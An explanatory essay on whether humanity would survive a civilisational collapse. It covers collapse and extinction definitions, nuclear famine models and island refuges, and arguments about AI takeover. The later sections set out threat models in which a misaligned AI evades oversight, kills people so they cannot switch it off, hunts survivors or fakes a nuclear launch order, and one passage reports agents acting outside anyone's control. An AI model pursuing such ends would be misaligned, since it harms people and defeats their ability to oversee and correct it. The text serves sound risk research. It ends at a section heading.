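# Would anyone survive? Artificial intelligence and human survival after a civilisational collapse

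## What collapse, extinction and recovery mean, and where AI enters

Human extinction is the death of all humans. A civilisational collapse is the loss, over most of the world, of the government, industry and trade that people now depend on, including power grids, fertiliser plants and container shipping. A collapse could kill billions, but most researchers who have studied nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters expect that some people would survive. A future artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a different kind of disaster from a war or a plague, one that kills everyone. But AI might also warn people of hazards in time, and help the survivors of some other disaster to feed themselves and rebuild.

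Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that some people in the AI industry believe AI could kill everyone within the decade. Others think that even an advanced AI could not easily do so, as Vermeer (2025) argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and that AI would do survivors more good than harm. People on both sides often use the same words for different outcomes, and the choice of outcome can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

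### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

The main forecasts define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, which today means about 800 million people. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a proposal for a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918 meets the lower threshold, with estimates of its toll running from 17 million to 100 million, but not the 10% one, because it killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive. Even the Black Death and the Mongol conquests may not meet the 10% definition, because although each killed about 20% of the world's population, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, they did so over a few decades. A global catastrophe in the 10% sense may therefore have no precedent in recorded history.

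Collapse is defined by the loss of the systems that sustain civilisation rather than by a death toll. In her study of whether collapse would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez counts an event as a collapse if nearly all of the world's critical systems fail at once for more than six months. She lists these systems as industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. By that standard, half of humanity could die without a collapse, and she thinks some regions would keep their systems running if the buildings, roads and power lines stayed intact. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, but they set no numerical threshold and leave researchers to specify which capacities they mean and how they measure the loss.

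Forecasters often count humanity as extinct while some people are still alive. One large source of estimates is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the tournament's organisers, defines extinction as a world population below 5,000. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The tournament could therefore count humanity as extinct even if several times the minimum viable population were still alive. A group below the minimum would not necessarily die out either. Rodriguez mentions that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800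 years ago, and that population grew despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

Near-extinction is a looser term still. One series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus defines it as a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years, which could leave 400 million people alive. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes Metaculus at 0.3% for human extinction by 2100, against 3.66% or 12.16% for a 95% fall, depending on how the site combines its users' predictions. Different people answered the two questions, so the definition probably does not explain the whole gap, but the larger figures are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

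Much of the writing on AI uses a still wider category, existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects a simpler definition, that an existential catastrophe is just the extinction of the human species. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people stay alive and perhaps prosper but lose for good any real influence over where civilisation goes. Because irreversible collapse and disempowerment can both leave people alive, a high estimate of existential risk from AI is not always a high estimate of the chance that AI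 will kill everybody.

How much people disagree about AI risk can depend heavily on which outcomes and what period they are asked about. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI argue for eight weeks. The study counted both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. Jhrosenberg, posting for the team on a forum, defined such a collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%.

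Recovery means that survivors return to farming, then to industry and science. It need not reproduce today's institutions or machines. Studies of survival often don't examine recovery. Rodriguez, for example, asks only whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation, and sets aside the possibility that survivors stagnate for centuries and then die out. Showing that survivors would never recover is harder than showing that they would recover slowly because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to rebuild by some date does not show that a society has lost the ability to rebuild.

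### Three probabilities

The problem has three parts: the chance that a collapse happens, the chance that someone survives it, and the chance that the survivors recover. Write *p* for the chance of a collapse over some period, *x* for the chance that it leaves no survivors, and *r* for the chance that survivors, if there are any, recover. Then

- the risk of extinction through collapse is *p* × *x*;
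- the risk that people survive but never recover is *p* × (1 − *x*) × (1 − *r*).

The quantity *x* is the conditional extinction risk, the chance of extinction if a catastrophe happens. A person can be pessimistic about *p* and optimistic about *x*, or the reverse. Published forecasts usually give the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of extinction, and dividing the second by the first gives *x*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for pandemics from engineered germs, using the tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters' figures imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% and a yearly pandemic risk of 0.08%, so *x* is 0.2%. The experts' figures imply risks of 0.02286% and 0.58%, so *x* is 3.9%. The experts thought such a pandemic was about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, and about twenty times as likely to cause extinction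 if it happened.

The same split helps in deciding what to do about a risk. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from growing to a global scale; both lower *p*. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from becoming extinction. It depends on people living all over the planet, some of them cut off from outside contact for months at a time or with several years of food in store. A refuge is a place whose isolation or supplies let a group outlast a catastrophe. Resilience lowers *x* and also raises *r*, since Cotton-Barratt and colleagues hold that a catastrophe can cause extinction either by killing everybody or by preventing a long-term recovery.

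Extinction need not follow a collapse, because a sufficiently lethal event could kill everyone before the loss of power or trade made any difference. For AI, the formula's *p* must therefore stand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, whether or not a recognisable collapse comes first. People could also lose control of their future gradually, by handing over one decision after another. That would involve no catastrophe, so *p* would not cover it, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for it.

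### Which AI

In this debate, "AI" refers to very different systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Researchers set the threshold differently. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

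The leading AI systems of late 2026 can act as agents, which plan, use software tools and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, outside anyone's control, attacked the AI-hosting site Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later had to warn more than a hundred outside organisations about its systems' activity. Many of the proposed routes to extinction still depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, according to Sienicki and Sienicki.

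Intelligence by itself would not be enough either. A program that excels at mathematics may affect nothing outside the room where people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki look at how much a system can do without human approval, what it can access, how long it keeps running and how well it plans against opposition.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI takeover is the seizure of decisive control over the world by one or more AI systems. Neither requires a machine that is conscious or hates people. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. People would die because their survival played no part in its plans. A misaligned system need not attempt a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that although control over resources would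 help a system reach many different goals, it does not follow that every capable AI would seek it.

### AI as cause and AI as bystander

AI could cause a collapse, or something else could cause one in a world that has AI. People arguing about survival often confuse the two cases, and treat a point about chatbots and clean water as an answer to one about AI takeover.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways in which AI could cause a global catastrophe. People could use it to wage more destructive wars, or it could help a military crisis escalate. AI could also advance dangerous sciences, especially biology, faster than governments can manage them. Finally, people could lose control of a general AI, which he links most directly to extinction. A review of 58 works, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ*, sorts 95 scenarios in a similar way but adds a group in which a few people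 use AI to seize power. According to the review, the number of scenarios in a group does not indicate how likely they are.

These routes leave survivors in different positions. If a terrorist designs a virus with an AI's help and releases it, people in a refuge face the same danger as they would from any other pandemic of that severity. After a takeover, however, the AI would still be running. It could in principle act against the survivors, which would raise *x*, or keep the land and energy they would need to rebuild, which would lower *r*.

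If AI did not cause the collapse, as with a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war that it did nothing to start, it could instead improve people's chances. Better warning could lower *p* for hazards that people can prevent or contain. Advice on water, crops and disease could lower *x*, and a store of technical knowledge could raise *r*. All of this assumes that the AI still works. Most people use AI over the internet, and a collapse would probably shut down the data centres that run it. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run offline, could keep working on a computer with its own source of power. AI could also leave people worse off, because those who had long relied on it for practical knowledge might have less of their own when it failed.

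### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented. They show how the quantities combine and are not estimates of anything.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leaves no survivors | Extinction risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with a non-AI cause | 10% | 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| The same collapse, with AI help for survivors | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 percentage points |
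| AI catastrophe | 2% | 20% | 0.4 percentage points |

The AI catastrophe is a fifth as likely as the ordinary collapse but adds four times as much extinction risk. If AI help halved the chance that an ordinary collapse leaves no survivors, from 1% to 0.5%, extinction risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points, an eighth of what the AI catastrophe adds. Even if AI help ensured that an ordinary collapse always left survivors, the risk would fall by only 0.1 points. The 0.05-point reduction would offset the AI catastrophe only if that catastrophe left no survivors 2.5% of the time instead of 20%, or if its probability were 0.25% instead of 2%.

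Suppose survivors never rebuild after one in ten non-AI collapses. That adds 10% × 99% × 10%, or about 1 percentage point, to the risk of permanent collapse, which is ten times the extinction risk from the same event. If AI help cut the failures to one in twenty, it would reduce that added risk by about half a point, more than the whole extinction risk from the AI catastrophe. On these invented figures, someone who cares about rebuilding as well as survival could then judge AI to be protective overall, provided that people also recover from the AI catastrophe. If they never did, AI would add another 1.6 points to the risk of permanent collapse.

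## Historical records and models of collapse without AI

Nobody has seen a global collapse, so the belief that some people would survive one rests on indirect evidence: estimates of how long leftover food would last, models of the climate after a nuclear war, and the history of societies that lost much of their population. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to an interview with her, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she assumed three catastrophes of increasing severity and judged how likely each was to end in extinction. She did not estimate how likely the catastrophes are, so her answers concern only *x*, the conditional extinction risk.

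| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Share of people killed at the start | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| People left at that point | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Damage to infrastructure and climate | None | Major damage, severe cooling | Extensive damage, temporary cooling |
| How long supplies last | Up to a year for billions of people; a year to a decade or more once numbers fall | About a year to a decade or more | Well over a decade |
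| People who survive in the longer run | Up to 10 million by hunting and gathering, or hundreds of millions by farming | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
| Rodriguez's view of extinction | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez calls the study a first step. She warns that her supply estimates rest on "particularly poor sources" and reports spending five to ten hours on one part of the analysis and about an hour on several others.

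### Half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives

Rodriguez doubts that her mildest case would cause a collapse everywhere. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding after a catastrophe, thinks collapse is likely if half of humanity dies, or even if fewer do. People who share his view often point out that modern systems save money by pooling their spare capacity, which lets one failure spread. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which volunteers ran imaginary power companies, each supplying ten cities. Companies that could move surplus power between cities were 35 times more likely to black out all ten at once.

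After a collapse, people would first live on what was left in shops, warehouses, pharmacies and fuel tanks. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term she takes from Dartnell. Its length depends mostly on how many people there are to feed. She calculates that the supplies would last four billion people several months to a year, though in the later interview with Wiblin and Harris she said that strictly rationed supermarket food and grain would last less than a week. Either way, the food would run out long before most people had learned to grow their own. She expects armed groups to seize what they could until only 10 to 100 million people remained. The supplies might then last a decade or more if people ate the perishable food first.

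The world's one to two billion subsistence farmers would have the best chance of surviving. Rodriguez thinks that at least a tenth of them would keep the land and tools they need, which alone would leave more than 50 million people alive. Everyone else would have to learn how to survive, and some past groups failed to. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have libraries. She looked in a best-selling survival handbook for the techniques that would have saved several lost expeditions, and found almost all of them. But finding a technique in a book doesn't show that hungry people could use it. She suggests testing this with a survival guide and some camping supplies, though she did not run the trial herself.

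One reader who commented on the study thought her far too pessimistic about this case, because half as many people need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land. They could also eat the crops already in the fields and much of the world's livestock, including about a billion cattle. Another reader was more pessimistic than she was. This reader expected workers to stay at home well before deaths reached 50%, and had concluded that soldiers could not replace them. If fear of infection then stopped people from cooperating in groups of more than about 100, they might have to hunt and gather, and so many hungry people could wipe out the plants and animals they needed. The two readers' expected death tolls differed by billions, but neither reader predicted extinction.

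### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could kill many more people through hunger than through its explosions. Bombs that hit cities start firestorms, which lift soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Researchers use a climate model to estimate how a given amount of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight, then use crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting harvests and catches. From these, they work out how many people each country could feed without imports. The table gives results from 2022 for four of the wars they modelled.

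| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States and Russia, with their allies and China also hit, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

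In the largest modelled war, farmland cools by almost 15°C at most, and the calories from the main crops fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. But the model covers countries with 6.7 billion people, so there would still be food for more than a billion. Australia does best, because its wheat harvest rises or falls only slightly.

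The models behind these totals assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that all stored food is gone after a year. They do not include a switch to hardier crops or to foods that need little light, such as seaweed and mushrooms, so the famine could be smaller than estimated. It could also be larger, because the models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from extra ultraviolet light.

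The size of a food shortage doesn't directly determine how many people would survive. One of Rodriguez's readers pointed out that if there were too little food for everyone and people shared it equally, everyone could starve. Extinction is less likely if some countries keep their food and some people hoard it. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of human extinction. No model produced that figure, but it shows that a researcher can consider eight billion deaths far less likely than five billion.

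Rodriguez's second case is harsher than any of these wars, because 90% of people die before the famine begins. She assumes that the war also destroys 55% of supplies, since about that share of humanity lives in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. In the models she used, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. Some people could therefore keep farming in places such as New Zealand, and others could fish. They would need to survive this way for at most ten years before ordinary farming became possible again elsewhere.

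Fallout would kill many more people but would probably not reach everyone. An older estimate is that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so Rodriguez scales the area down in proportion, to 7.5%, though she admits that this is naive. The world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors could also melt down if abandoned, but Australia has only one. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, about 2% of Australia's area, and only a small part of the contaminated land was deadly.

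Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that if research on nuclear winter is biased, it probably overstates the danger, because much of it dates from the 1980s, when arsenals were far larger and alarming results were politically useful. She also noted that clouds are very hard to model and might make the real cooling worse. The survival of the species depends less on the average effect than on whether any region escapes the worst of it.

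### Island refuges

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, asked which island nations could feed their own people if a war, a volcano or an asteroid dimmed the sun. They applied published crop models to 38 island nations, according to Patsnap's *New Zealand one of few island nations with potential to produce enough*, and also assessed how well each might withstand the catastrophe's other effects. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best at feeding themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023).

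New Zealand imports its refined fuel, and without fuel its farmers would struggle to harvest their crops or move them to the cities. The researchers said in a University of Otago press release that they knew of no plan for such a catastrophe and didn't know whether anyone had considered what to ration first. Refugees from hungrier countries would probably arrive too. New Zealand might therefore collapse even if it had enough calories for everyone, though its people would have to fail very badly for nobody to survive.

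The same islands could also shelter people from a pandemic, since a country surrounded by sea can close its borders. Boyd and Wilson note in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* that islands did relatively well during COVID-19, though they find weaknesses in even the best candidates. COVID-19 was also a mild test, because ships kept delivering fuel and medicine throughout. Australia and New Zealand look promising against both pandemics and nuclear winter, so much of the hope for survival in two quite different catastrophes rests on the same two countries.

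### When 800,000 people are left

Rodriguez's most severe case leaves one person in ten thousand alive. Food is then less of a problem than it was for larger populations. In theory, even the scarcest supplies would last 800,000 people 50 years, and the grain would last them centuries. In practice most of it would spoil first, so she estimates that supplies would last well over a decade. The greater danger is that people would be too thinly scattered for any group to be large enough to sustain itself.

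The minimum viable population is a genetic idea. Everyone carries some faulty genes that do no harm unless a child inherits the same fault from both parents. In a small group most people soon become relatives, so more children inherit two faulty copies. Chance also permanently removes useful variants from the group. Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people is meant to leave enough variety to avoid both problems. She told Wiblin and Harris that about 300 people worldwide might be enough, even if they started out living apart, as long as their descendants found one another within a few generations. The smallest population she knew of that had recovered in another species was 40 tigers, and they had a lot of human help.

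Human ancestors may once have come close to this range. Using the genomes of living people, Hu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed very small for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute the result because different methods of reconstructing past populations do not show such a severe fall. Even if it is right, those ancestors knew how to live off the land, but most survivors of a modern collapse would not know how.

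Rodriguez calculated how far scattered survivors would have to search to find each other if the 800,000 were spread evenly over the land. Bands of ten would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another band, and groups of 100 an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She ignored mountains and seas, which would make meeting harder, but she expects people to gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Petrol would stay usable for about five years and diesel for ten, and someone might get a radio working. Her main worry is that groups would avoid each other for fear of disease, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation.

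Much of Rodriguez's optimism about the later years comes from simple arithmetic. If *n* groups each have a chance *q* of dying out, independently of one another, the chance that all of them die out is *qⁿ*. The 800,000 survivors would make 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. At 90%, the highest figure she finds believable for groups of that size, it would be about 1 in 5,000. With eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, it would be 17%.

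The weak point in Rodriguez's arithmetic is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Every group would live under the same darkened sky, and might carry the same germ or the same distrust of strangers. If there is a 5% chance that some common cause kills every group, extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups' fates makes her arithmetic too optimistic. She thinks the links would be weak, because a drought or an earthquake affects one region at a time. In 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, such disasters killed over 3.5 million people, just under 0.2% of humanity.

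She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even without a damaged climate. At one point in the study she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the 800,000 case. One reader thought this was a slip, which seems right because her summary and calculations both support "fairly unlikely".

### What past collapses show

History has many regional disasters that killed a large share of the population, and people usually recovered from them. The Black Death killed about half of Europe. Labour became scarce, so poor workers could demand higher wages and more rights. Rodriguez is unsure about a theory that the plague also helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Diseases brought by Europeans killed up to 90% of people in some parts of the Americas. The reader who found Rodriguez too gloomy about her first case argued that food production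 per person did not fall among the survivors of either disaster.

The Western Roman Empire slowly lost its government, its army and some of its skills, while other societies around it, including the Eastern Empire, went on thriving. Many people left the cities. Recovery can be very fast. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the atomic bombs destroyed about 90% of the buildings in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but some trains were running by about the second day and telephones were working a day or so later.

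These cases are weak evidence about a global collapse because other places were always still functioning. The rest of Japan could send engineers and food to the ruined cities, and people leaving Rome could walk elsewhere. The same is true of smaller feats that Rodriguez found encouraging, such as Bosnians under bombardment who put car engines into rivers to generate electricity, or Cubans who bred oxen to pull ploughs when they lost Soviet trade. Medieval Europeans also had an advantage over people today, because nearly all lived close to the land and most food came from nearby.

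Rodriguez partly answers this last point. Modern societies depend on each other far more than ancient ones did, so a failure in one can bring down many. But once they have collapsed, those links are gone. Small farming communities would then lose little from a breakdown on another continent, and in that respect they would resemble the societies that survived past disasters. This argument applies to the years after a collapse, not to surviving the collapse itself.

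Past disasters are also an uncertain guide to violence. Sociologists who study hurricanes and earthquakes find that people mostly help each other and that looting is rare. But people hit by a hurricane expect help to arrive, and none would come after a global collapse. Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies in her first case. She thinks it would die down once the remaining survivors had enough, because growing food takes cooperation and thieves need someone to steal from. But people also fight for revenge, for power, and out of fear that the other side will strike first, and they can have these motives even when they have enough to eat.

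### Rebuilding industry

Even if survivors returned to farming, they could remain without industry for so long that an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them all. Rodriguez thinks this is unlikely. She told Wiblin and Harris that her best guess was that survivors would regain modern technology within a couple of thousand years at most. Humans and their close ancestors have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, so such a natural catastrophe would probably not happen in that time.

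A population could recover quickly. At the fastest growth ever recorded, 2.2% a year in the 1960s, one that had fallen by 90% would return to its old size in about a century. Rodriguez estimates about 240 years for a farming society. Even this slower recovery would require growth of nearly 1% a year for more than two centuries, which would be hard to sustain while families lost many of their children to disease.

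Skills are harder to restore. In a large population, a few pupils in each generation match or surpass the best teacher, so the craft survives. If only a handful of people learn it, there may be no such pupil, and each generation does it slightly worse than the last. This is one explanation for reports that some Polynesian islanders lost the ability to build boats and that one group of Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire. People may also fail to revive a technology even when they can see examples of it. Roman concrete stood all over Europe for centuries while nobody made more of it, and Rodriguez dates the first modern use of concrete to about 1800.

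She replies that the most useful knowledge is usually the most widespread. Only a few people can perform brain surgery, but millions know that germs cause disease, and that alone would put survivors far ahead of their ancestors. No single person knows how to run a power grid, but many people know parts of it, and some of the manuals would survive. She calculated that many chemists with doctorates would remain if 99% of humanity died. She expects some critical trade to disappear altogether only at losses of around 99.99%. Books would help, but they can rot within years in a humid climate. If recovery took a thousand years, people would need to copy the important ones by hand repeatedly, starting well before they could use them to build machines.

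Fuel is the other obstacle. The first industrial societies used up much of the coal and oil that lay close to the surface. What remains is often deep underground or under the sea, where nobody can reach it without machines that themselves depend on fuel. One of Rodriguez's readers argued that a catastrophe would leave more fuel for each survivor, since half as many people could run the best half of the wells. That works if the wells keep running, but it helps much less if people return to them after 300 years, when the pumps have rusted and nobody remembers how to refine the oil.

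Survivors would have some advantages that the first industrialists lacked. They would not need to mine much metal, because they could salvage it from the ruins. They could start with high-yielding crops, and they would know that electricity exists and that moving water can produce it. But no society has yet built an industrial economy without cheap coal, so we don't know whether these advantages would be enough. The case for eventual recovery is therefore weaker than the case for survival, and the range of estimates should be wider for *r* than for *x*.

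A rebuilt civilisation could fight another war and collapse again. Rodriguez's main worry about the long run is that humanity could repeatedly rebuild and collapse until a natural catastrophe strikes when it is vulnerable.

### Hazards that do not look for survivors

Almost all of this evidence concerns hazards that do not pursue survivors. Survivors in New Zealand would not draw more soot toward them, and a virus cannot cross an ocean to an island that has closed its ports. Much of Rodriguez's reasoning depends on this, because it makes some regions safer than others and lets one group live while another dies. An adversary that pursued survivors could take away both advantages. One of Rodriguez's readers thought most of the extinction risk from war lay in a future with much deadlier arsenals, including millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered germs, and billions of robotic drones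 that hunt people down, even in bunkers.

The human record is also a biased sample, because only survivors can study it. Suppose a species like ours had an even chance of dying out in every 10,000-year period. It would nearly always be gone within 100,000 years. In the rare case where it lasted, its historians would see an unbroken run of survival, just as people do today. Our long survival is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, which matters for any attempt to use it to set an upper bound on natural extinction risk. This bias does not affect evidence about grain stocks or how wheat grows in the cold, and it hardly affects the record of regional collapses, because people elsewhere were left to notice when a society disappeared.

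The historical evidence is limited. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which leaves researchers deeply uncertain. Rodriguez can compare the death of billions only with a few plagues, one well-known imperial collapse and two bombed cities. Her case for survival is strongest where it relies on very large margins, such as 800 million people against a minimum of 1,000, and weakest for the very small populations that would matter most.

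Rodriguez's three cases also become more dangerous as deaths rise, which may be too simple. A reader of the study argued that a less complete collapse could carry more risk. After the near-total collapse Rodriguez has in mind, people could barely feed themselves, and she doubts they could launch a nuclear missile or spread a germ across continents. In a milder and probably more likely collapse, some regions would keep their electricity, transport and laboratories. They could still use their weapons, but the treaties, command structures and balance of power that had restrained them might be gone, and billions of deaths would give them reasons for revenge. Even after a total collapse, this protection might last only months, years or decades, because people could regain the use of weapons before they rebuilt the institutions that control them.

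Rodriguez thinks survivors would be too widely scattered for such weapons to kill them all, unless only a small region remained habitable. If everyone left alive were in Australia, for example, one group might attack another with nuclear weapons without realising that the fallout could make the whole country uninhabitable.

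## The argument that general AI would leave no survivors

Rodriguez's case for survival is that thousands of groups would live through the same catastrophe in different places, and all of them would have to fail for humanity to die out. People who expect general AI to leave no survivors think that being numerous and spread out wouldn't help much, because an AI that had taken over the world could hunt for the remaining groups or make the whole planet uninhabitable, and it would still be there centuries later.

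Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people, so that it does more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. In that week it designs proteins, gets a laboratory to make them, and uses them to build tiny machines that can copy themselves. It could then rearrange the solar system before anyone reacted, and people would die because the AI had other uses for their atoms. Yudkowsky stressed that he had only imagined this scenario. He also advised engineers to assume that an AI will have unlimited power, because doing so exposes bad designs. That is a sensible rule for designing AI, but it isn't evidence that an AI would have such power.

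*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual reasoning to two ideas in Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable AI could pursue almost anything. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. Neither thesis establishes that an AI could do this. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated power as a separate condition, so that a badly chosen goal leads to extinction only if the AI's intellectual advantage lets it kill everyone.

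Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) reports their argument that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity in the process. They do not claim certainty, and they compare their title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. *Resources for Part II* describes the book's detailed story of extinction as one possible future, not a prediction.

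Most of what follows concerns *x*, the chance that nobody survives if an AI takeover happens.

### An AI that responds to survivors

Unlike a virus, an AI could search for people in hiding with satellites and drones, notice which attacks had failed, and try something else. An AI that had learned how to kill one group could use the same method on the rest, so the fates of separate groups would not be mostly independent, as Rodriguez assumes they are.

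The AI would also need a reason to kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than securing everything the AI owns against a future rival, or monitoring clever people who were trying to evade detection.

That is a much stronger reason to kill engineers who have computer chips and data centres than to kill fishermen in Vanuatu, who could not build a superintelligence for many generations. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer by the educational site AISafety.info, forecasters in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament similarly noted that large populations already live in remote and harsh places and could outlast a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might leave these people alone because they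 would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

Hunting them would also take effort. In the first months after a takeover, an AI might need all its drones and fuel to fight more dangerous opponents. Later it could search every island, but by then the islanders would be even less dangerous. Replying to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. According to another reply to Soares, even several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with a human body. If so, Soares's argument about monitoring applies mainly to an AI that is not yet secure.

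In a comment on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. The reader suggested that it could remove those dangers with an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without human workers. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that human coups usually kill few people, and that an AI which killed many could provoke a stronger response than one that gained power quietly. His critics pointed out that coup leaders hold back because they want people to rule over and fear foreign sanctions, reasons that might not apply to an AI.

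The critics are right that coups are a poor guide, but their argument better supports the claim that many people would die than the claim that everyone would. Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people would help an AI any more than killing 30%. There is even more reason to doubt that killing the last 1% would help, since they would be scattered, hungry and without factories. Researchers at RAND studied the separate question of whether any weapon could reach them, and described their study in Scientific American.

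Another reader of the notes thought that a nuclear war might be an AI's quickest route to power, provided that enough robots, power stations and factories survived for it to rebuild. The AI could start one by breaking into military systems or faking a launch order. If several AIs were competing, each might risk starting a war before another did. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. That estimate looks optimistic compared with the 2022 famine models, but even in those models there is enough food for some people to survive.

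### Growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable

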